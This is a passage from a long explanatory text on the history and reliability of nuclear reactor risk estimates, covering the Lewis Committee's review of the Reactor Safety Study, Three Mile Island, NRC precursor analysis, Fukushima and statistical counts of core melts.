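The second figure is a million times larger than the first. To get a single answer, the team took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

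It called this procedure the square-root bounding model.

Lewis and colleagues accepted the general idea behind it. If an analyst is unsure which model is right, he can assign each model M a degree of belief Q(M) and average the failure probabilities P(M) that the models give:

P = Σ P(M) × Q(M)

This requires a set of models that covers every possibility without overlap. The team had only two, and it assumed that the truth lay midway between them on a logarithmic scale. The committee found no reason to believe that. It thought the independent model "so low as to be absurd" and wrote that the arbitrariness of the whole procedure "boggles the mind".

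The ordinary average of the two figures, which gives each model equal weight, is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times the study's answer. The independent model adds almost nothing to a weighted average, so the result is almost exactly 10⁻⁶ multiplied by the probability the analyst assigns to the common-cause model. To get 10⁻⁹, the analyst would have to be 99.9% sure that the rods fail independently, and nobody on the team had claimed to be that sure.

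Even under the study's own lognormal assumption, 10⁻⁹ is the median, not the mean. If the two models mark the ends of the usual 90% range, the error factor is 1,000 and the mean is nearly 7,000 times the median, which is higher than the figure the team chose as its upper bound.

| How the two models are combined | Probability that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 1 in 1 trillion |
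| Geometric mean (the study's choice) | 1 in 1 billion |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 2 million |
| Common-cause model only | 1 in 1 million |
| Mean of a lognormal with the two models as its 90% range | 1 in 150,000 |

Critics concentrated on the square-root rule because it could be proved wrong, whereas most other disputes about the study were over engineers' differing judgments. The committee did not think the rule had the largest effect on the final result. But the study team also used it for earthquakes, and it helped them conclude that these added little to the risk.

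### What experience with scrams showed

A better estimate of shutdown failures was available by 1978. NRC staff had looked for cases in which a reactor's scram system, which inserts all the control rods in an emergency, could not have worked. They found one at the Kahl reactor in Germany, where every new relay in the scram circuit stuck because its plastic coating had not cured properly. The relays failed together from a common cause, a possibility the independent model excludes.

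One failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of about 1.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year. If a crew tests the system every month, a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, or about 4% of a year. The chance that the system is out of order at the moment someone needs it is then

0.0015 × 0.04 ≈ 0.00006

or 6 in 100,000 per demand. Lewis and colleagues noted that this was four to five times the study's figure.

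The committee asked whether this single case of faulty relays might be a chance occurrence from a large set of very rare events, and so show little about how often scrams fail. But a similar fault had turned up at the Monticello plant in the United States during tests before it opened, which made bad luck a less convincing explanation. The estimate also has the advantage that another ten years of operation will either confirm or correct it, which is not true of the square-root model.

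### When an opinion can serve as a probability

Critics also objected that many of the study's inputs were only opinions. Lewis and colleagues replied that without such opinions the team could not have drawn any numerical conclusions about failures, and they defended the practice by comparing it to horse-race odds.

The committee said the comparison holds only when the people judging have a great deal of experience with the system. A handicapper sees the result of each race within minutes and loses money when he is wrong. An engineer who has maintained pumps for twenty years has learned about pumps in much the same way. Nobody has comparable experience with reactor pressure vessels bursting. Ordinary industrial vessels do burst now and then, but they don't combine high pressure with intense radiation. The committee thought very large errors were likely only in cases like this one, and wanted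 analysts to mark such cases clearly and treat any result that depended on them with extra caution.

The study often did not make clear whether a number was a measurement, the output of a model or somebody's judgment, which the committee found "quite annoying". Readers therefore could not work out how much of the core melt frequency rested on the kind of opinion that the horse race example supports.

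### Sequences that nobody had listed

The committee considered it trivially true that no set of trees can include every possible accident. It therefore asked whether the missing sequences could together change the total risk by a factor of two or more, and its members disagreed on the answer.

Some committee members concluded that accidents missing from the study might raise its risk estimate by a small multiple at most, not by a factor of ten. Since the study came out, other analysts had recalculated several of its accident sequences, but nobody had found a new one that would double or triple the risk. These members also considered accident precursors, which are real events that go part of the way to an accident and then stop. They argued that if important sequences were missing, their early stages should have begun to appear in several hundred reactor-years of operation. None had, with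 the possible exception of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

The strength of this argument depends on how often an accident's early stages occur without leading to a melt. Suppose that unlisted accidents melt a core once in 2,000 reactor-years, ten times the study's total rate, and that their early stages lead to a melt one time in 100. Those early stages would have occurred about 15 times in 300 reactor-years, and somebody would surely have noticed. But if one early stage in three leads to a melt, the expected number is only about 0.5, and the chance of having seen none is 64%. The precursor argument is therefore good evidence against unlisted accidents that need many separate failures, but poor evidence against a single event that disables several safeguards at once.

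Von Hippel did not share the majority's confidence. In a footnote, he doubted that anyone could apply the method to a system as complex as a nuclear plant and be highly confident that the total probability of its many known and unknown accident sequences was well below the limit set by experience. That limit was about 1 in 100 per reactor-year, so he doubted that the method could justify most of the reduction from there to the estimate of 1 in 20,000. He did not claim that the true probability was higher than the estimate.

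The other members conceded much of this about common causes. The study team had looked for shared failures only within sequences it had already selected on other grounds. It could have missed a common cause that activated a sequence it had discarded because that sequence seemed to need several unlikely failures. The committee proposed to stop relying on trees for this purpose and deal with the initiating events directly. It listed eight, including fire, earthquake, flood, massive electrical failure and human error. If a plant can withstand each of these, it matters less whether an analyst has traced every way these events could cause harm.

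The study's treatment of earthquakes was weak. The team assumed that at least two safety systems must fail before the core melts, and used the square-root rule to calculate the probability of a joint failure, although an earthquake shakes every system at once. The team also forgot to count the number of pairs of systems that could fail. Hsieh and Okrent, at the University of California, had made different assumptions, which allowed for errors in design and construction, and found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk.

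Design defects were another gap, because they don't show up in component failure records. Lewis and colleagues gave two examples from aviation. When a baggage door failed on a DC-10, the floor beside it buckled, and the hydraulic lines ran along that floor. A Boeing 747 that struck the runway lights at San Francisco lost two of its three hydraulic systems but landed safely, because the designers had routed the third separately. A fault tree that treated the three hydraulic systems as independent would look the same for both aircraft.

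### The Browns Ferry fire

The fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, on 22 March 1975, was the most serious accident at an American commercial water-cooled reactor up to then. It began with a human error and damaged the cables of several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The builders had broken the rule that cables for duplicate systems must run apart to prevent a fire in one tray from disabling both.

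Water in the reactor was boiling away, and the crew had to keep the pressure low so that the available pumps could replace it. Seven of the eleven pressure-relief valves failed early in the fire, and the other four stopped working after five and a half hours. The only remaining source of water was a pump meant for driving the control rods, which was too small in the long run. The crew restored the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

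The study's team had calculated afterwards that, once the fire had started, the chance of a core melt was about 1 in 300. Part of the calculation concerned the last four valves. Their failure would have been more dangerous earlier, when the reactor was boiling off its water faster, so the team wanted the probability that they might have failed sooner. It assumed that failures occur at random with an average delay of five and a half hours, which makes the chance of an earlier failure

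1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

But the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they failed because the crew had used them so often that the tank ran out. The failures were therefore not random. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same formula would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank of fuel about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

The committee would not say whether Browns Ferry had been a near miss. A meteorite that falls within a hundred yards of someone is a near miss because it lands at random, but the hundreds of cars that pass within five feet of a driver on a two-way street are not, because their drivers are steering them. Most of what happened at Browns Ferry also had definite causes, and an analyst who replaces them with random variables can get almost any probability.

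That refusal leaves a large uncertainty in the total. One such fire in about 300 reactor-years, with a 1 in 300 chance of causing a core melt, adds about 1 in 90,000 per reactor-year, a fifth of the study's core melt frequency. If the chance of a melt were 1 in 30, fires alone would add twice the study's entire core melt frequency.

The committee concluded that the study had not predicted the fire, since nobody reading it would have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. It also cautioned against making too much of this. A bridge hand of thirteen spades gets into the newspapers, although every other hand is just as improbable. Among a great many rare events, one or another will happen fairly often, and this does not prove that anyone misjudged the probability of the one that happened. The committee admitted that it did not know enough about the fire to say whether this reasoning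 applied.

### Operators who make things worse or better

People had started the fire, but they had also saved the reactor by improvising with equipment intended for other purposes. A fault tree can represent human error much more easily than improvisation. An analyst can estimate how often a technician leaves a valve shut, but can hardly list in advance the ways a resourceful crew might find water. The trees also had no simple way to include timing, although an operator may have only a few minutes in which an action will help.

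None of the seven members specialized in human error, and they were surprised at how few outsiders had commented on the study's treatment of it. The experts they consulted thought the team had done well with poor data, much of it from outside the nuclear industry, though nobody had reviewed the work in depth. The committee thought the study had probably underestimated how far operators can limit an accident. It also thought the team might have overlooked sequences in which human error has serious consequences, as it did at Three Mile Island in March 1979. It saw no way to weigh these two possibilities against each other.

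### A report that reviewers could not follow

The full study was nearly a foot thick and had no index. Checking a calculation meant following it from the main report to one appendix and then to another. About thirty pages on common-cause failures appeared word for word in both the main report and one appendix, and a second appendix referred readers to both without noting that they were identical.

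Lewis and colleagues treated this as more than a question of style, because nobody could test the core melt frequency against experience. Confidence in it had to come from other specialists who had followed the arithmetic and found it correct. Few organisations had the money or staff to check it, and most of the people qualified to do so worked for the reactor industry. Those who did comment got a poor response. One company's reviewer told the committee that, by his count, 34 of the 45 deficiencies he had found in the draft remained in the final version.

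The committee also examined the team's evidence that fault trees agree with experience, a chart of 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of 4 of the observed one. These cases turned out to involve simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single component with a known rate. The chart shows that the team looked up the component rates correctly, but it doesn't support the way fault trees combine many components into a system, which was the part that needed testing.

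The committee was most critical of the executive summary, which it described as a reassuring statement for the public rather than a summary of the study. Several reviewers had asked the team to label the deaths in its charts as early deaths, and the team had not done so. The summary also put too little emphasis on the uncertainty in the consequences. The study had assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of later cancers regardless of a person's age. If radiation instead multiplies the existing cancer rate for the rest of a person's life, the number of cancers could be four times higher. Early deaths would triple if the victims received only minimal medical treatment.

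The Union of Concerned Scientists accused the team of dishonesty. It had found memoranda in which a team member set out two ways to cover quality control in the industry, one of which was to collect only favourable evidence. The committee rejected the accusation, noting that he had recommended the other approach, but found it hard to understand how the team could have seriously considered the first. Von Hippel dissociated himself from that part of the committee's report.

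### Advice for cases without data

Even without reliable probabilities, drawing the trees shows how an accident could develop and which safeguards would have to fail. When data are missing, the committee recommended still drawing the trees, stating the limits of knowledge, and putting upper and lower bounds on a probability where possible. It wanted no "pressure to quantify" anything that could not be quantified. For the three control rods, it would have preferred bounds to a single number, provided that the bounds were close enough to be useful and that the analyst carried them through every later stage of the calculation.

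The committee also approved of the team's decision to leave sabotage out of its totals. The totals therefore do not cover all of the risk, and readers tend to forget the omission.

Comparing accident sequences required less precision than calculating absolute figures. The study ranked small pipe breaks, transients and human errors above the large pipe break, and this ranking could hold even if the individual numbers contained large errors. The committee complained that three years after the study, the NRC's research and inspections still did not reflect the ranking.

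### The industry's reply

The Electric Power Research Institute replied that the study's estimate could be too low, but by less than a factor of 4. A factor of 4 would raise the core melt frequency to 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, still within the study's own uncertainty range, which extended up to 1 in 4,000. The institute was in effect defending the error band that the committee had called far too narrow. Loewenstein, the institute's director of safety and analysis, had sat on the committee and recorded no dissent from its statement that nobody could say how large the error was.

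The operating record was too short to settle this either. Even if the chance of a core melt were 1 in 500 per reactor-year, 40 times the study's estimate, there would be a 55% chance of seeing none in 300 reactor-years.

The committee's figures allow a rough check of one part of the claim. In the study, failure to shut down accounted for about 1.2 of the 3 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years at the boiling-water plant. Replacing the study's scram failure rate with the rate from experience, and its ten serious transients a year with the NRC staff's six, raises the total from 3 to about 5, well within a factor of 4. But that plant had an automatic device that trips its recirculation pumps when a scram fails, and in the study's calculation this made a melt after a failed scram ten times less likely. Many boiling-water reactors did not have the device in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978.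 Without it, the total rises to about 34 per 100,000, or 11 times the study's figure.

About a third of American plants were boiling-water reactors. If none of them had the device, this one correction would roughly triple the average core melt frequency of all American plants. The institute's factor of 4 could still hold for that average, but only if fires, earthquakes and every unlisted accident together added very little. The factor was probably wrong for an individual boiling-water plant without the device, although the scram failure rate in this calculation depends on the single failure at Kahl.

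### The Commission's statement of January 1979

Before responding to the committee, the NRC asked its staff how much they had relied on the study in licensing reactors. Lewis (1979), an agency lawyer and not the committee's chairman, sent the results to a licensing appeal board. The staff had found many documents that mentioned the study but only three uses that needed reconsideration. One was a report on scram failures that had used the study's core melt frequency as a benchmark for setting a safety goal. The staff also acknowledged that most of the agency's letters on the subject had not properly stated the uncertainties. Some people inside the agency argued that the study had contributed to faulty decisions.

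The NRC issued its policy statement on 18 January 1979, and its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent it to Udall and two other committee chairmen in Congress. In 1975 the agency had praised the study as "a soundly based and impressive work". It now accepted the Lewis Committee's findings and withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary". It agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and that the study's absolute values "should not be used uncritically" in regulation or public policy. The Commission also wrote that it did not regard the study's "numerical estimate of the overall risk of reactor accident" as reliable.

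The Commission did not withdraw the study itself or reject its method. It expected its staff to keep using parts of the study wherever the data and techniques were good enough, and it said it "supports the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking".

Instructions issued to the staff on the same day turned these terms into rules. The staff could use the method to rank accident sequences and compare designs, but could not base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities. The agency would send out the study only with the committee's report. Staff who cited the study's overall results to compare reactor accidents with other dangers had to state how uncertain the reactor figures were. They also had to mention the difficulty of placing high confidence in estimates "well below the values set by experience", an objection von Hippel had raised in a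 footnote.

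## Reactor accidents and near misses since 1979, compared with the estimates

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's policy statement, part of the core melted in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It was the first core melt in a commercial reactor of the type that the *Reactor Safety Study* covered. Analysts could now compare the study with an actual accident, and within a few years they were using the study to interpret thousands of smaller failures.

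### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down, but the auxiliary pumps that should have taken over did not work, which Bartel attributes to an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open. The control panel indicated it was closed, so cooling water kept escaping. According to EPRI Journal (1980), the magazine of the electricity companies' research institute, the standard readings suggested the system was overfilling. The operators therefore cut back the emergency pumps replacing the lost water. About an hour later they also stopped the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate as steam formed, and the fuel overheated. Some radioactive gas escaped, but the melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel and the public received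 no significant dose.

Three Mile Island combined a transient, a small leak and human error, all of which the *Reactor Safety Study* had ranked as greater risks than a large pipe break. Little radioactivity escaped, as the study had predicted for most core melts. But none of the study's accident sequences included operators turning off pumps they needed because they had misunderstood their instruments. The team also had not examined a Babcock & Wilcox reactor like the one at Three Mile Island. The pressurized-water plant it studied, Surry, had a Westinghouse reactor, whose steam generators work differently.

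Whether this counts as a successful prediction depends on the level of detail. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an NRC memorandum on near misses, judged that an analyst could readily have predicted which functions would fail, but that the methods of the time did not model errors of commission well. An error of commission is a harmful action, as opposed to the omission of a required step. A fault tree can include an operator forgetting to start a pump, but listing every sensible-looking action that would make things worse is much harder.

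The operating record contained a more specific warning of the Three Mile Island accident. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio, and the operators there also turned off the emergency pumps. The core was unharmed because they found the open valve after about twenty minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. The NRC's list of the 52 most significant near misses of 1969–1979, which Minogue attached to his memorandum, places a loss of coolant on that date near the bottom. Even with hindsight, the NRC gave a low rank to the event that most resembled the accident.

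The accident was also weak evidence against the study's central estimate of core melt frequency, but it did not rule out the study's range. American reactors had accumulated roughly 450 reactor-years by then. At the central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt over that period is about 2%. At 1 in 4,000, the upper end of the range, it is about 11%.

The Three Mile Island accident had a much greater effect on the method's reputation. Tom Murley, who later directed the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled that the January statement "had a chilling effect on the staff". The agency's historian, Wellock, writes in the NRC's short web history *The Reactor Safety Study* that PRA was dead "for two months". The official inquiries into the accident then called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered it important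 for licensing, new designs, and setting research and inspection priorities. In a 1983 remark quoted by Lochbaum, Robert Bernero, who headed the agency's risk analysis division, said the nuclear community had been so preoccupied with using PRA to show that plants met a safety goal that it neglected the uses that "had anticipated a TMI-type event".

### Turning near misses into a frequency

The Lewis Committee had recommended using the study's trees to analyse real events, and the NRC began doing so at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes two measures for ranking accident precursors. The hypothetical plant with two backup generators from the first section can illustrate both.

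The first measure, conditional core damage probability, applies when an initiating event has occurred. Suppose the plant loses outside power and generator A starts normally. In the event tree, the analyst replaces the frequency of that loss, 0.1 per year, with 1, because it happened. The analyst keeps the ordinary failure probabilities of safeguards that worked, since they might have failed. With 10% of failures shared, the probability that both generators fail, and so the event's conditional core damage probability, is 0.0037. If A had failed and B had worked, the analyst would set A's failure probability to 1 as well. The conditional core damage probability would then be the chance that B fails given that A has failed, which is 0.0037 / 0.03, or about 12%.

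The second measure covers safeguards that were out of order although nothing called on them. Suppose a test shows that generator A has been broken for three months. Over that time the plant would expect 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 losses of outside power. If A broke for a reason peculiar to itself, B has a failure probability of about 3%, so the chance of losing all power during those months was

0.025 × 0.03 = 0.00075

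With both generators in their normal state, the core damage probability would have been about 0.00009, so the increase was about 0.00066. If the cause might be shared, the analyst has to use 12% for generator B, and the result is four times higher.

To get a frequency, the analyst adds up the probabilities for all the events in a period and divides by the reactor-years:

frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

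In 100 reactor-years, plants of this type would lose outside power about ten times, and 10 × 0.0037 / 100 gives 3.7 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the same as the original event tree. Precursor analysis counts how often the first steps of an accident occur but still relies on the model for the later ones. Minogue made this point when he called the core damage frequency the programme's least reliable result, because it comes at the end of the tree, where estimates are extrapolated rather than observed.

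The example also shows how the same risk can be counted twice. The ten losses of outside power already account for the plant's whole risk, including the chance that a generator is broken at the time. Adding a separate term for every broken generator counts some of that risk again. Bernero warned in his foreword to the first study that its mixture of counted events and general failure probabilities could be interpreted in several ways.

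### The first precursor study

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, covered 1969 to 1979. They started with about 19,400 reports that plant owners had filed with the regulator, mostly about problems with single components that did not matter by themselves. They selected 529 reports for detailed study, keeping events in which a whole safety system had failed, more than two things had failed together, or something unusual had happened, such as a relief valve sticking. They classed 169 of these as precursors, and for 52 of the precursors they put the probability of severe core damage at 1 in 1,000 or higher.

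Minarick told the Commission that his team had checked its screening by repeating the whole process on a random 10% of the database, according to the transcript, NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report* (1982). The team concluded that it had found about 83% of the precursors in that sample. Many reports were so cryptic that it was hard to tell what had happened.

The study's core damage frequency was 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s core melt frequency, although core damage is a slightly broader category. Three Mile Island contributed most, with a probability of 1 because its core had melted, followed by the Browns Ferry fire. The third-largest contributor was a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California, where a worker dropped a light bulb into a control panel. The short circuit cut off power to instruments, the steam generators lost their water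 supply, and the reactor later cooled down too fast. Minogue thought this event arguably belonged to a class of accident that PRA had not previously covered.

Most of the inputs were much closer to the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimates than the total was. Many of the frequencies of initiating events and failure probabilities of safety functions were within a factor of ten of the study's medians. One exception was small losses of coolant, which Bernero told the Commission occurred about ten times as often as the study had assumed. Minogue attributed the rest of the difference in the total mainly to common-cause failures and subtle interactions that the PRAs of the time could not model. About 38% of the significant precursors involved human error. The rate of significant precursors did not demonstrably vary with plant age.

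The estimate was fragile because one accident accounted for about half of it. In his preface, William Cottrell, the director of the Oak Ridge centre that ran the work, asked whether anyone could say if an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected every 4 years or every 100 under the conditions of early 1979. He roughly calculated that the total could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. A single accident in 450 reactor-years is consistent, at the usual 90% confidence level, with any rate from one in 95 to one in 8,800 reactor-years.

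### The industry's recalculation

In *Board Notification*, Purple (1982) sent the study to the boards hearing licensing cases. He noted that its estimate of accident probability was much higher than those of earlier studies, and that it was a contractor's assessment, not the NRC's position. He also wrote that modifications the agency had since required should remove about 85% of the risk. That would leave a risk of between 1 in 3,900 and 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, at least five times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure.

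The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had set up after the Three Mile Island accident, reassessed the main events and concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. Dividing by 30 gives between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 6,700, most of the way back to the 1975 figure. Lochbaum compared the two sets of calculations for the ten worst events. The industry's probabilities averaged 11.8% of the NRC's, but that includes Three Mile Island, on which both agreed because the core had melted. The other nine averaged about 2%. For the Browns Ferry fire, the industry's probability was less than a hundredth of the NRC's.

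Some of the industry's objections were sound. The Oak Ridge trees were general ones that did not always match a plant's actual equipment, and they made little allowance for operators improvising, which had saved Browns Ferry. But the industry's analysts also lowered the result in two other ways, which Minogue described. They extended the operating years into 1982 without adding any precursors from the extra years, which is a plain error. They also counted repairs that plants made after the accidents, which is reasonable in a forecast for 1983 but not in an estimate of how dangerous the reactors had been before 1979, the period the study covered.

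After reviewing the comments, Oak Ridge and its contractor reduced their range only slightly, to between 1 in 770 and 1 in 290. A preliminary look at 1980 and 1981 gave an estimate of about 1 in 4,000. Minogue took this as a sign of improvement, but was cautious because the estimate rested on only eight significant events.

The programme still runs, with a much lower threshold. A degraded condition now counts as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million to the probability of core damage. For an initiating event, the probability must reach 1 in a million or a plant-specific threshold, whichever is higher. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, found ten precursors in 2024, mostly from failures of emergency diesel generators. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period. Only two reached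 1 in 10,000. Both were losses of outside power, and together they made up about 65% of the decade's summed probability of core damage.

In the 1970s American reactors had an event with an estimated core-damage probability of at least 1 in 1,000 about once every nine reactor-years. In the recent decade they had one of at least 1 in 10,000 about once every 480 reactor-years. The NRC now models each plant separately, so some of this fall may come from changes in the calculations, but such a large change is hard to explain without a real improvement. Failures of emergency diesels are less reassuring. They produced 16 precursors in three years, equalling the highest number in the programme's history, though Hunter found no statistically significant trend over the decade.

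### From finding weaknesses to relaxing rules

Some later uses of PRA followed the Lewis Committee's advice closely. The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important route to a core melt, and in 1988 the NRC issued a rule requiring plants to cope with it. That same year it asked every plant owner to look for severe-accident weaknesses, and all of them chose to use a PRA. PRAs of individual plants had already shown that extrapolating from two reactors to a hundred was misleading. The plant studies published by January 1983 estimated an average core-melt frequency of about 1 in 3,300 per reactor-year, six times the 1975 figure. A larger NRC study of five plants, published in 1990, drew on 15 more years of data and, according to Bartel, found them safer than the 1975 study had.

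The agency gradually extended its use of PRA from finding weaknesses to deciding what to require. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using PRA in all regulatory matters as far as the data and methods allowed, alongside its older engineering rules. In 1998 it issued guidance on how an owner could use a PRA to justify changes to its licence, such as less frequent testing. These decisions depend on the size of the risk estimates as well as on the ranking of accidents.

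Lochbaum argued in 2000 that the plants' risk estimates were unreliable. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri share a standardised design, yet some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway, according to the plants' own studies. The owner of Watts Bar in Tennessee first calculated that it was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, its older sister plant, but recalculation reduced the ratio to two. The studies also assumed that plants complied with safety requirements, although owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. Sites, maintenance and operating practices differ even between plants of the same design, so not every gap is an error. But the recalculation suggests that the original gap between Watts Bar and Sequoyah came more from the analysis than from differences between the reactors.

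### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the three operating reactors shut down and emergency generators supplied power for cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, and all three cores melted over the following days. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had designed it for a wave of about 6 metres, and the ground around the affected reactors was about 10 metres above sea level.

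The assumed height underestimated the hazard, although evidence of larger waves was available. Deposits left by a tsunami in 869 showed that very large waves had reached that part of the coast. In 2008 the company's engineers used a government assessment of offshore earthquakes to calculate a possible height of 15.7 metres. The company commissioned further study but did not build new defences. As an illustration, suppose waves high enough to flood the site arrive once in 1,000 years and flooding almost always leads to a core melt. Flooding alone would then cause about 1 core melt per 1,000 reactor-years, 20 times the frequency in the *Reactor Safety Study*. Improving the pumps or valves inside the plant would not reduce that frequency much.

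The company's PRAs could not have shown this, because they dealt with faults that started inside the plant. Analysts had the means to include external hazards. The NRC's 1990 study covered earthquakes and floods, and American utilities had assessed such events at their own sites. Tsunamis had often struck the coast at Fukushima. The completeness problem there therefore came from a decision about what to include. Readers who saw only the resulting frequency could not tell that the largest contribution was missing.

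The flood also invalidated any calculation that treated the safeguards or the reactors as independent. If three reactors each had an independent chance of 1 in 20,000 of melting in a year, all three would melt in the same year about once in 8 trillion years. The water disabled 12 of the site's 13 emergency generators. Two of the 12 were air-cooled and survived, but the switchgear that connected them to the plant flooded. The thirteenth, also air-cooled and on slightly higher ground, kept working at Unit 6. Operators there shared its power with Unit 5, and neither reactor melted.

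The accidents then made one another worse. Explosions injured workers and damaged equipment that crews were preparing for other units. Hydrogen from Unit 3 spread through shared ducts and blew up the Unit 4 building, even though Unit 4's reactor held no fuel. PRAs had usually analysed one reactor at a time and assumed that its crew could concentrate on it.

### Counting core melts

By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, enough to make some estimate of core melt frequency without an event tree. The estimate depends on which accidents are counted. The narrowest reasonable count includes only commercial power plants where a large part of a core melted, and treats each site as one accident. That gives three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. Counting each reactor separately raises the total to five.

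Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that no Western country used, and it tended to gain power as its cooling water boiled. Analysts who leave it out should also leave out the operating years of its type, which total only about 400. Analysts could also widen the count to include smaller amounts of melting in reactors that generated electricity, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. All the counts below leave out military and research reactors.

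| What the count includes | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with large-scale melting, without Chernobyl and its reactor type | 2 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Sites with large-scale melting | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Reactors with large-scale melting, without Chernobyl and its type | 4 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Reactors with large-scale melting | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Reactors with any known melting, including the four smaller cases | at least 9 | 1 in 1,600 or higher |

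Every rate in the table is between 3 and 12 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s central estimate of 1 in 20,000. Chance could account for part of the gap. With three accidents, the 90% interval runs from 1 in 17,700 to 1 in 1,900. The study's central estimate is just outside that interval, and the upper end of its range, 1 in 4,000, is well inside. The average of the plant studies published by 1983, 1 in 3,300, fits the world record better than either figure. This may be partly luck, since those studies described American plants of their time.

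The 1975 study's estimate also did not cover Soviet or Japanese reactors. American plants had accumulated about 3,700 reactor-years by 2011, with one core melt. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about 17%. For American plants, the estimate therefore looks low but not absurd, and three decades without another melt made it look better than it did in April 1979.

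### Statistical studies and the choice of reference class

In *How Safe Is Nuclear Power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) used past accidents to estimate a rate of one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years, or one every eight or nine years for a world fleet of about 440 reactors. They also tested whether the rate had fallen as operators gained experience and found little or no sign that it had, depending on the list of accidents they used. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no complete list, so they relied on one compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and another by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool.

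*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) used a much larger set of events, including every accident or incident that cost at least $20 million. The rate of such events had fallen since the 1970s, and dropped markedly after Chernobyl, to about 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. In the paper's models, an event ten times as costly is only about three or four times as rare. The models gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years. These estimates do not account for any improvements made after 2011.

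Counting accidents by cost gives a larger sample and better statistics, but cost does not measure danger to the core. It depends on the price of replacement electricity, how widely a government evacuates, and whether an owner repairs or abandons a plant. The sample can therefore include expensive repairs at plants whose cores never came close to melting and miss dangerous events that cost almost nothing.

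Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) took a third approach in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi Core Meltdown Changed the Probability of Nuclear Accidents*. They objected that ordinary methods treat years as independent, although one accident changes safety practice for years afterwards. Their model gives recent years more weight, and its expected risk of a core melt in the following year rose tenfold after Fukushima. This sensitivity is useful if the accident revealed a weakness common to many plants. Much of what it revealed, though, concerned tsunamis on one coast, so the tenfold increase does not apply to an inland reactor in France.

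Defenders of lower estimates reply that old accidents belong to a different reference class, the set of cases used to calculate a frequency. Today's reactors have better instruments, better-trained crews and equipment that owners added because of those accidents. The record gives this argument some support, since two of the three major accidents happened in roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years and only one in the next 10,500. But if the rate had never changed, chance alone would put at least two of the three that early about 19% of the time. Three accidents are too few to show whether learning has occurred, which helps explain why the studies disagree about it. The precursor data are better evidence of improvement, at least for the United States, because they contain many more events.

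The world total passed 20,000 reactor-years around the end of 2024, with no core melt since 2011. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, the chance of going that long without one was about 23%, so the gap is only weak evidence against that rate. The added reactor-years lower the simple rate for large-scale accidents to about 1 in 6,700 reactor-years.

### When each accident becomes an exception

In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), the sociologist John Downer argued that calculated accident probabilities keep their authority because experts find reasons why each accident does not count against them. He described four such reasons. Defenders may argue that the assessment was never wrong, since the tsunami exceeded what the plant was designed for. They may say that the failure was peculiar to Japan or to an old reactor, or that the calculation would have held if people had followed the rules. Or they may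 accept that the assessment was wrong and say that engineers have now fixed the problem. Each reason can be partly true, but if one is always available, no accident can show that the probabilities are too low.

In a 1983 NRC paper, Minogue compared the precursor estimate with the published PRAs and found the two "not inconsistent" after excluding Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. He excluded them because he assumed that repairs had dealt with accidents of those kinds. These three events contributed most to the estimate, and each had exposed something the models handled badly, so excluding them made agreement likely.

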